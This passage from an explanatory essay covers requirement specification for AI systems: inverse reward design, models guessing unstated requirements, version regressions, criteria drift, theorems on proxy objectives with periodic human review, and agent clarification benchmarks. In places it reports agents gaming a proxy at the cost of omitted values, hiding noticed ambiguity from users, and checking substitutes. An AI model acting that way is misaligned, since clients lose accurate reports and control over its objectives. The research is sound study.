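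The method also needs a model of how designers make mistakes. The paper uses a simple one and leaves more systematic errors to later work. If there was a tray of seedlings in the yard and the contractor didn't notice the cart crushing it, the calculation would treat his oversight as a sign that seedlings don't matter. The method also requires information about what he had in mind and what else he could have said. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, likewise assumes that the set of objectives the designer could have chosen is known.

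Worst-case planning can also be too cautious. It avoids good surprises along with bad ones, so the cart might not take a new concrete path that would save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be an important remedy.

### What language models do without being told

A language model can meet some of a client's unstated requirements without anyone listing candidate objectives. Training gives it habits, such as starting an explanation with a summary, and some of these happen to be what the client wants. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens.

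The researchers chose three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each task, they collected possible requirements from existing prompts, from brainstorming by a language model, and from mistakes that smaller models made. Three people per task marked the requirements they considered important, and the researchers kept 20 per task that at least one person had marked. Each prompt stated 10 of its task's 20 requirements, and the researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often. Programs and another language model checked the outputs. A person who reviewed 1,095 of these checks agreed with 95.6% of them.

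The main test used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Omitting a requirement lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average. A model counted as having "guessed" an unstated requirement if at least 98% of its outputs for a given prompt met it.

| Unstated requirements | Share guessed |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Apply to every input | 53.2% |
| Apply only under some condition | 22.9% |
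| About format | 70.7% |
| About content | 39.9% |
| About style | 32.0% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Taken from models' mistakes | 21.5% |

Developers' prompts thus contained many instructions that the models would have followed anyway. The models were much worse at guessing conditional requirements, such as warning travellers about bad weather. Even the 22.9% figure may be too high, because the checker passed any output to which a condition did not apply. A model could ignore a rule that mattered for only 2 of 100 questions and still count as having guessed it.

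The 41.1% guess rate depends on which requirements the researchers collected. About 42% of the requirements came from smaller models' mistakes, which probably made the list harder to guess, but the list also included easy ones, such as writing the product description in English. The guess rate was only 25.1% for two additional tasks, health advice and lesson planning. Yang and colleagues describe the results for these tasks as very similar, which is true of the overall pattern but not of the guess rate.

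### When the prompt or the model changes

A model that guesses a requirement under one prompt may miss it under another. In one study, even after the researchers excluded requirements that conflicted with one another, compliance with unstated requirements had a standard deviation of more than 7 points across prompts, compared with 0.8 for stated requirements.

Yang and colleagues also compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most updates left compliance almost unchanged or improved it. But compliance with unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. Updating GPT-4o from its May 2024 version to its August 2024 version made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text.

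A developer could easily miss such a change. If r is the share of inputs to which a requirement applies, v the share of those where the model violates it, and n the chance that the developer notices, the number of outputs she must read to have a 95% chance of catching it is

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − rvn)

Suppose a reminder about visas matters for 20% of travel questions, and the model forgets it half the time. To have a 95% chance of noticing the problem at least once, the developer has to read 29 answers to travel questions if she notices every omission, or 59 if she notices only half of them. She has to repeat this check after each update.

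Performance also changes unevenly between more recent models, at least on stated instructions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 test items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as worse if its success rate clearly fell by at least 20 points. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, yet 8.3% of the items got worse. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 under scoring that forgave small deviations in format. A person reading the answers might not care about such deviations, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so easier tasks would probably show less change.

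Developers often update a system by changing only the model's name in the code. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) calls the assumption behind this practice fundamentally flawed, after finding that new versions in six model families lost some of their predecessors' ability to judge search results. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether signals such as the new model's confidence could predict which cases would get worse, and found none that worked across tasks.

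A model's behaviour may change even when its name does not. In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function on two consecutive days. The first version passed every test, and the second failed one. The paper suggests that an unannounced change to the service may have caused this, but two attempts can also differ by chance.

### Stating everything

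Writing every requirement into the prompt can reduce the share that a model meets. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B met stated requirements 98.7% of the time when each prompt contained only one. With 19 in the prompt, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. If failures were independent and equally likely for every requirement, 85% average compliance would mean that only about 5% of answers met all 19.

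Some requirements conflicted. For example, explaining code to a beginner is harder if the explanation must also cover error handling. Other requirements were met less often even without an obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points.

Later work supports the general finding. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) calls the decline with more instructions robust and says it has been replicated many times. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment with five models in which almost no answers followed every rule once there were 80. This is less severe than it sounds, because a model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time would follow all of them in fewer than 2% of answers.

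How well a model follows instructions depends on more than how many it is given. Kutomanov found that GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 simple rules, each replacing one word with another, at a success rate of 95%. The larger GPT-4o did worse with 19 of Yang and colleagues' requirements, which were more complex and sometimes conflicted with each other.

Yang and colleagues' figures don't show that leaving requirements out at random is better than stating them all, which they call an "anti-pattern". In the two additional tasks, compliance averaged 83.6% for stated requirements and 59.5% for unstated ones, which works out to about 72% if half the list is stated. When 19 requirements were stated, compliance averaged 78.5%. The comparison is rough because these averages may cover different models, but it suggests that with a longer prompt, a model can follow each instruction less reliably and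 still meet more of the requirements overall.

Leaving some requirements out of a prompt can improve the results. Yang and colleagues used a search program to choose which of 20 requirements to state, based on how well Llama met all 20. Average compliance rose from 79.7% to 83.5%, and the prompts became more than 40% shorter. Another program, which rewrote the prompt using feedback on each requirement, reached 85.5%. In code generation, *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports cases where stating a limit on the input led a model to write a faster program with a bug. When the prompt omitted the limit, the model wrote a simpler program that worked.

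Both programs needed a check for every requirement, including those they left out of the prompt, so a developer can shorten a prompt this way only if she already knows what the client wants.

### Whether better models will guess well enough

Some people expect these problems to fade as models improve. In Yang and colleagues' main test, o3-mini guessed about a fifth more unstated requirements than Llama. But all three models in that test are now old, as is Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which they report the results also held.

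*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests to a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing a pair of wireless earphones, one each. The model has to realise it should switch the sound to mono, or each person will hear only one channel. The weakest model met all the requirements in 4.9% of the scenarios and the strongest, GPT-5.2-pro, in 48.3%, which supports the view that more capable models are better at guessing unstated requirements.

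But newer versions were not always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. The drop after GPT-5 is far larger than the margin of error. The pass rates are a poor guide to how models handle ordinary requests, because the researchers, who work at the data company Labelbox, kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The test does not cover later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

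Many of the failures happened because the model acted without checking information it could have found, such as a calendar entry. Better models could plausibly learn to check, but they cannot look up a fact that only the client knows. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that the losses from incomplete prompts can hardly be reduced without information from the user. Some requirements do not exist when the work starts. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the first version of a program was usable in 64% to 80% of runs, depending on the model. In tasks where the client supplied new information later, none of the 540 first versions met the final requirements.

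A good guess is enough for a single request whose result the client can check. If the travel adviser reminds a user about her visa, she gets what she needs whether or not the prompt mentioned visas. The opposing view, that a good guess does not meet a requirement if it can change without notice, is therefore too strong if taken literally. But a company that runs the adviser for years needs it to keep giving the reminder after each update, and today's outputs are weak evidence that it will.

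A model can also stop meeting requirements stated in the prompt, though this happens less often than with unstated ones. Yang and colleagues recommend testing every known requirement after each change, whether or not it is in the prompt. The company can then rely on the model to meet an unstated requirement until a test fails. But it cannot write a test for a requirement it has never noticed, even if the current model meets it.

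### Guesses that the client can inspect

A guess is easier to correct if the client can see it. With inverse reward design, the contractor could print the cart's candidates and learn that it gives "seedlings" a probability of 0.5. Even without the formula, the grower could tell the contractor that seedlings matter.

*HiddenLens* (2026) describes a tool that identifies unstated assumptions in written requirements and generates questions about them. For "Doctors can update patient records quickly", it generated the assumption that an update takes less than half a second in 95% of cases while many people are using the system, along with a question about what "quickly" should mean. The half-second limit may be wrong, but a hospital manager can see it and object before anyone builds the software.

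When a language model starts work without asking about missing requirements, its result includes its guesses about them. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a function that finds the maximum value in a list containing both numbers and text. The model consistently wrote code that returned the largest number, but the task's author had wanted the largest whole number. The model's answers did not indicate that the request was ambiguous.

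Some developers look for a model's hidden guesses by running the same request several times and checking whether the programs behave differently. Richter and Papadakis tested this with three models on short programming tasks whose descriptions had been made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. In 50% to 73% of cases, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved the same way on the test inputs, and in 23% to 55% of all cases, the programs shared the same wrong behaviour. Not all of these errors were misreadings, since the programs also shared the same wrong behaviour on about a tenth of the tasks with their original descriptions. More attempts revealed more alternatives, but agreement between attempts was still poor evidence that the model had understood the client.

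A model can also keep relying on an unstated guess after the client supplies the missing fact. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) reports that 15 models averaged 90% when given a complete instruction and 65% when given the same information in pieces over several messages. The models tended to assume the missing details early, propose a full solution, and then rely too heavily on it when later messages contradicted it. If the grower mentions in her fourth message that the greenhouse has no signal, the model may keep revising a design that needs an internet connection.

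## Asking the client and revising the requirements

The grower mentions in her fourth message that the greenhouse has no signal, which she has always known. A month later she may add that the app raises too many alerts, and in July that a new buyer refuses sprayed tomatoes. The contractor has to change the app each time, but a better question at the start would have prevented only the first change.

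### Three ways a requirement can change

A client may reveal a want she already had, such as offline use. Any rework is then the price of not asking.

A client may also want something new once she sees results. After a week of false alerts that send her to healthy plants, the grower says she will check at most ten alerts a day. The contractor can't learn this limit until she has used a version of the system, but he can give her a rough one early, while it is still easy to change.

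Circumstances may also change. There was no new buyer yet when the contractor wrote the specification, so neither an interview nor an early prototype would have revealed the buyer's rule. The contractor can only keep checking whether his assumptions still hold.

To tell these apart, the contractor can ask whether anything outside the project has changed, and whether the client would have given the same answer on day one. Her memory is a poor guide to the second question, because people easily believe they wanted something all along. A dated note of what she said at the start is more reliable.

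### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that people form standards while looking at results. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool for checking language models' outputs. It suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs good or bad, and picks the automatic checks that agree best with those marks. Nine practitioners who had deployed language models tried it, mostly on a prompt that extracts the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

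Participants often didn't know what they wanted before they started marking, although the tool was designed as if they would. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output with an extracted entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant, who had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

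People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Starting with grading helped, and one participant who had not done so said the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples first. Those who graded first still refined their criteria later.

The sessions lasted about an hour, and most participants worked on a task the researchers had supplied. Some of the drift may therefore come from participants getting to know an unfamiliar job, which a tomato grower with twenty years' experience would not need to do. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. They reasonably compare this to how courts keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive, but a one-hour study can't test the comparison.

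Later work has found similar changes. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that people refined and added criteria after reviewing outputs, and raises the question of how much this reflected a real change in standards rather than a reaction to quirks of those outputs. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated a language model's answers during two weeks of ordinary use, then rated them again an average of about 44 hours later. The revisions were concentrated in particular conversations, and the evidence of a shift in one direction was strongest for ratings of trust. Some participants changed their ratings after trying the advice, for example by cooking a recipe. Eight people are too few to estimate how common this is, but a client who approves a system on delivery day may likewise change their mind after using it. Researchers have also designed tools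 for this problem, such as the one described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which derives scoring rules from examples so that users don't have to state their criteria first.

### What a revision costs in a trained model

Changing a requirement in ordinary software often means changing a few lines of code, but with a trained model the amount of rework depends on which part of the work contains the old requirement.

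| What the grower says | What the contractor has to redo |
|---|---|
| "The new buyer pays less for sprayed tomatoes" | Move the threshold |
| "It has to work without a signal" | Train a smaller model on the same labels |
| "Yellow leaves from lack of nitrogen don't count as sick" | Relabel photos, retrain and test again |
| "Warn me before there are spots" | Grow or find infected plants, test them in a laboratory, photograph them and retrain |

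Moving the threshold takes a minute if the model returns a probability and the contractor kept her priorities out of the training loss. Relabelling takes longer. If the student needs 30 seconds for each photo, 4,000 photos take about 33 hours. Here the new definition of "sick" is narrower, so he only has to recheck the 2,000 photos he had marked sick, which halves the time. If the definition were wider, he would have to recheck the healthy ones instead.

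He would need almost no time if he had recorded the name of each condition, because the contractor could then move nitrogen shortage from one group to the other in software.

The last request is the most expensive because relabelling the photos cannot meet it. A laboratory needs the leaves themselves to test for blight, and the student threw them away months ago.

The 800 held-out photos need new labels too. If the contractor corrects only the training photos, the model will lose marks on the test for doing what the grower now wants. Drift during the labelling is harder to see. If the student starts counting faint yellow patches as disease after his first 1,500 photos, the dataset will contain two definitions of "sick", and a model trained on it will learn some mixture of the two. Shankar and colleagues also noticed the opposite temptation in one participant, who twice marked an output as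 bad to stay consistent with his earlier marks rather than because he thought it was bad.

Retraining also produces a different model, which may fail a requirement that the old one met even if its held-out score is the same. The contractor therefore has to repeat every test, including those for requirements the grower has not changed.

### When regular reviews guarantee progress

An agent such as the greenhouse controller keeps acting while its client works out what she wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model of incomplete objectives to this case. The agent still optimises a proxy that omits some of the attributes the client values, but at intervals of length δ the client looks at the state of the world and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. Their results assume that utility U is concave and the resource function C is convex. Roughly, each further gain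 in an attribute adds no more utility than the last and uses at least as much of the resource.

According to Proposition 3, if the client wants a guarantee that holds however the agent behaves, the best she can do is switch it off immediately and gain nothing. The agent might raise an included attribute, such as revenue, at a tiny rate ε while lowering an omitted one, such as diversity, at the rate 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, it destroys 10,000 units of diversity for every unit of revenue it adds. The objective allows this because the proxy still goes up. Shortening the interval between reviews doesn't help, because ε can always be smaller.

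Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the agent is efficient, meaning it doesn't waste resources. The controller may still draw down the well, but only as far as it must to make the fruit heavier.

The client's choice of proxy then depends on what they call the sensitivity of each attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The sensitivity of attribute i is how much utility the client gains when a little more of the limited resource goes to that attribute. In the earlier website example, utility is the sum of four attributes and resource use is the sum of their squares, so the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). When revenue is at 2 and diversity is at 6.78, their sensitivities are 0.25 and about 0.074, so a little extra resource adds more than three times as much utility if it goes to revenue rather than diversity.

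According to Theorem 3, the client should put the J attributes with the highest sensitivities into the proxy and value them there as she really does. If these are strictly more sensitive than all the others, then within some neighbourhood of the current state, every efficient change that raises the proxy also raises her utility. In the proof, an efficient agent moves resources from attributes where they are worth less to attributes where they are worth more. The gain grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the error from treating the sensitivities as fixed grows with the square of the distance, so the gain is larger for small enough moves.

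Proposition 4 turns this into a procedure in which the client picks the most sensitive attributes again at each review and writes a new proxy. Her utility rises in every interval between reviews as long as the agent cannot leave the neighbourhood before the next one. If the agent can safely move a distance of 0.5 and moves at most 0.1 a day, she has to review it at least every five days.

The procedure can stop short of the best state. Suppose the website is at (4, 4, 4, 7.21) and the proxy can include at most two attributes. The three lowest attributes are equally sensitive, so no set of one or two attributes is strictly more sensitive than the rest. If the designers choose revenue and engagement, the agent may take resources from diversity, where they were worth just as much. The guarantee therefore no longer applies at this state, which has a utility of 19.2, although 20 is possible.

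Proposition 5 removes this limit by combining reviews with the assumption that the agent can hold every omitted attribute constant. At each review the client includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent trades one against the other. If it finishes each trade before the next review, the website reaches the best state in three steps:

| Attributes in the proxy | State afterwards | Utility |
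|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 4, 4, 7.21 | 19.21 |
| First and fourth | 5.83, 4, 4, 5.83 | 19.66 |
| First and second | 5, 5, 4, 5.83 | 19.83 |
| Third and fourth | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.00 |

In general, the process converges to a best state, though it may take many more reviews. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that both assumptions are hard to satisfy in a real system.

Without frozen attributes, reviews have to be frequent because the agent's own work changes what matters most. While the soil is dry, more water improves the tomatoes a great deal and the well has enough to spare. After two weeks of pumping, another litre adds little to the fruit and may leave the neighbour short. The objective that was right at the start of the month is now wrong, although neither it nor the grower's values have changed. If she reviews the results only at the end of the season, she sees the good and bad weeks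 combined.

She also has to know which attributes currently matter most. If she still thinks fruit weight is the priority when the well is nearly empty, frequent reviews will only lead her to confirm the wrong objective more often.

The theorems limit how many attributes the client can put into the proxy, but they assume that at every review she can observe all of them, including those too hard to measure for the original objective, and rank them correctly. They also assume that her utility function stays the same. They therefore apply to a client who reveals wants she already has, a few at a time, but not to one who discovers her standards by looking at results, as the EvalGen participants did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences and the limits of human rationality to future work. They also note that the agent must not interfere with the client's ability to change its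 objective.

### Coding agents that ask before they build

The practical benefit of asking the client questions has been easier to measure for software than for trained models, because automatic tests can check a finished program. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) uses 100 jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The coding agent gets an incomplete request and may ask a simulated client any number of questions. It then builds the software without further help, and succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test.

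For two models, the researchers compared this with building straight from the request and with receiving the complete requirements at the start:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before building | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking the client closed 62% of the gap between GPT-5.6 Luna's performance with only the request and its performance with the full requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models that had to ask, had a pass rate of 67% (95% confidence interval 58% to 76%). Luna, a much weaker model, did at least as well when it was given the full requirements.

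The 6% probably overstates how badly an agent misjudges what a client wants when it doesn't ask. The acceptance tests only work if the program starts in a certain way and uses certain input and output formats, and the agent had to learn some of these details from the client. A program that did everything the client wanted could fail because it used a different input format.

Agents also lost information after they had obtained it. In a separate run, each model answered questions about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the answers were wrong for 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed in conversation. For another 6% to 8% of all requirements, the model answered correctly but its code failed. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same two limits in *ICAE-Bench*, which has 480 tasks based on open-source projects. Asking recovered only part of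 the benefit of a full specification, and agents that learned more of the hidden requirements did not necessarily pass more tests.

The main reason to be careful with these results is that the simulated client has the complete requirements and never changes them. It also answers every question, after a second model has checked the reply for accuracy. Real clients changed their minds in some of the original conversations, but Li and colleagues kept only the final version. They also left out design work that is difficult to judge objectively, where clients are perhaps most likely to know what they want only when they see it. The experiment therefore measures how well agents find out what a client already wants.

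The original conversations support asking early. Of the requirements that clients disclosed after their first request, an average of 69% appeared in the first quarter of the recorded exchange. The rest came later, when an agent in this test would already have stopped asking. The records don't include when the freelancers began building, so we don't know how many of the late requirements were reactions to a first version.

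### Requirements that arrive in stages

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* introduces FeatureLoop, a collection of 61 tasks in existing software projects that more closely resembles work with a client who keeps adding requirements. In one task, a user of a drawing program first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes. The user later adds a new requirement, that the connecting lines find a new route when somebody drags a shape. If the user then reports that a line stays where it was, that is a correction, because the user had already asked for the line to move.

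Twelve models attempted every task in three ways, with the same final requirements each time. The table shows the share of tasks in which the finished program met all the requirements and the project's original functions still worked.

| How the agent received the requirements | All 12 models | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% | 27.9% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% | 37.7% |
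| In stages, with corrections | 64.1% | 72.1% | 63.9% |

An agent that received every requirement at the start had one session to finish. In the runs with corrections, agents got on average 2.3 further messages with new requirements and 2.4 with corrections, and each message gave them another chance to work on the program. The messages also reflected test results, because the evaluator checked which parts already worked before each new request and left them out. The agent could therefore infer that anything a message mentioned was still missing. For both reasons, the comparison doesn't show that clients should hold requirements back. A fairer one would give agents with the full list the same number of extra sessions.

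Evidence from shorter tasks suggests the opposite. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, models did much worse when they received the same information in pieces instead of all at once. The models in those conversations had no test results or working program to build on, which may explain why the findings differ.

FeatureLoop's more detailed figures are less encouraging than its final scores. When a stage failed its checks and the agent received corrections, the agent met all the requirements so far within two attempts in only 15.4% of cases. Of the repairs that fixed the reported problem, 20.9% left some other stated requirement unmet. When the researchers rechecked requirements that had once been met, 11.4% failed. A client who tests only the problem she last reported will miss many of these failures.

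In 75.3% of failed runs, the agents had not checked the function the way a user would reach it, or had checked a substitute. One agent tested its own routine for merging data, which worked, but the live program still used the old one.

In FeatureLoop, later messages add requirements but never withdraw earlier ones. The grower would be withdrawing one if she decided that nitrogen shortage no longer counts as sick. The researchers classified 85 of the 147 later groups of requirements as depending on information the agent could not have had before, so in those cases a real user could not have asked for everything at the start. But the user in the test is a program with a fixed script, so the test doesn't cover users whose standards change when they see the result.

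Both collections test software delivery, and neither experiment measures what happens when a classifier is retrained. A programmer can often add a function without touching the others, whereas retraining can change a model's answer to any photo. Since a coding agent breaks one in nine working requirements, a contractor who retrains a classifier has good reason to expect a similar problem.

### Agents that build models from vague requests

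*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) had agents train models for 51 prediction tasks whose targets were originally clear but had been made unclear. One task, about bicycle hire, originally asked for a prediction of the column "count". The vague version renames that column "val_1", adds an invented column called "val_2" that is about as easy to predict, and asks the agent to "predict value". An agent can therefore build a good model of the wrong column.

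| Model | Chose the wrong column | Wrong column after one question | Score, clear request | Score, vague request | Score after one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

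Anyone who has to pick one of two equally plausible columns will be wrong about half the time, so the error rates are weak evidence of the agents' judgment. The more serious problem is that at most 4% of final answers told the user about the ambiguity in a way that let her correct it, even though the agents' working notes sometimes acknowledged it. The client would usually have received a working model with a respectable held-out score and no clear warning that it might rely on the wrong column.

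The agents recovered much of the loss by asking one question, which they had to ask before training anything. But they were poor at judging when to ask. With a prompt that encouraged questions, they also asked about clear tasks, and 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions in the column tasks were about style. With a prompt that discouraged questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on the column tasks, asking questions on 94% of the vague ones and none of the clear ones. But on a second set of 61 tasks, where the researchers had removed the measure of success from the request, GPT-5.4 never asked and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions on only 5% of the vague ones.

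The difference may arise because two columns with meaningless names are visible in the data, but nothing in the data shows that a measure of success is missing. Similarly, the contractor did not ask about offline use because nothing in the photos suggested it.

The simulated client answers truthfully and at once, which makes the task easier than a real project. The data make it harder, since few clients have two unlabelled columns that are equally easy to predict. Stoisser and colleagues regard the results as showing how agents fail, not how often they fail on ordinary projects. The models tested are also no longer the strongest available. The experiment doesn't test revision, because the client never asks for something different after seeing the trained model.

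A developer who wants to improve such an agent has to measure how often it asks about clear instructions as well as vague ones. An agent that always asks would never miss a vague request, but it would be tiresome to work with. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that a newly trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and made the right decision on 83.95% of vague and clear ones together. Timing also matters, because an answer that arrives after training may require 33 hours of relabelling. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) records how far into a task an agent asks its first question.

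### Learning what she wants or getting used to what she got

If people adjust their standards to whatever a system produces, regular reviews with the client may achieve little. The contractor could deliver a mediocre app, wait for the grower to get used to it, and record whatever she now accepts as the requirement. The EvalGen participants who went from "all" to "most" proper nouns relaxed their rule to fit what the model could do.

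They may still have been right. Perhaps they saw that an occasional common noun did no harm and that their first rule was stricter than the job required. Their marks would look the same if they had just given up on enforcing the rule, so it takes further evidence to tell which happened.

The simplest way to check whether a client has changed her mind or only lowered her expectations is to offer her the old standard with no drawbacks. Suppose the grower wanted at most ten alerts a day and now says that thirty are fine. The contractor can ask whether she would switch to an app that sent only ten, caught just as many infections and cost the same. If she would switch at once, she still wants ten and has only stopped expecting to get it. If she would rather keep thirty because she has found that the extra walks help her spot broken pipes, she has learned something about what she wants.

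He can also vary which version people see first. The grower could start with a version that raises many alerts and her foreman with one that raises few, and they could swap after two weeks. If both end up wanting about the same number of alerts, they have probably learned something about the work from experience. If each prefers the version they saw first, habit is a likelier explanation. Two people are too few to prove either explanation, because they may have different tastes.

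Another method separates a change in the client's standards from an improvement in the system. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had participants rate research ideas in two waves, with some ideas repeated. It then subtracted the change in each person's ratings of the repeated ideas from their later ratings of new ones. Suppose the grower rated last month's app 6 out of 10 and rates the same version 7 today. Her standard has relaxed by one point, so if she rates a new version 8, it is about one point better than last month's, not two. The correction doesn't show whether her standard changed for a good reason.

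Consequences are better evidence of whether the grower's new standard suits her purpose. If she accepts more missed infections and loses no more fruit by the end of the season, it does. If she unexpectedly loses more, she accepted the misses without knowing how they would affect her harvest. This check takes months, and a bad season can have other causes.

The neighbour never sees the app and cannot get used to it. Even if the grower comes to accept missed infections, the blight that spreads from them does the same damage next door, so the contractor cannot assume the neighbour accepts them too.
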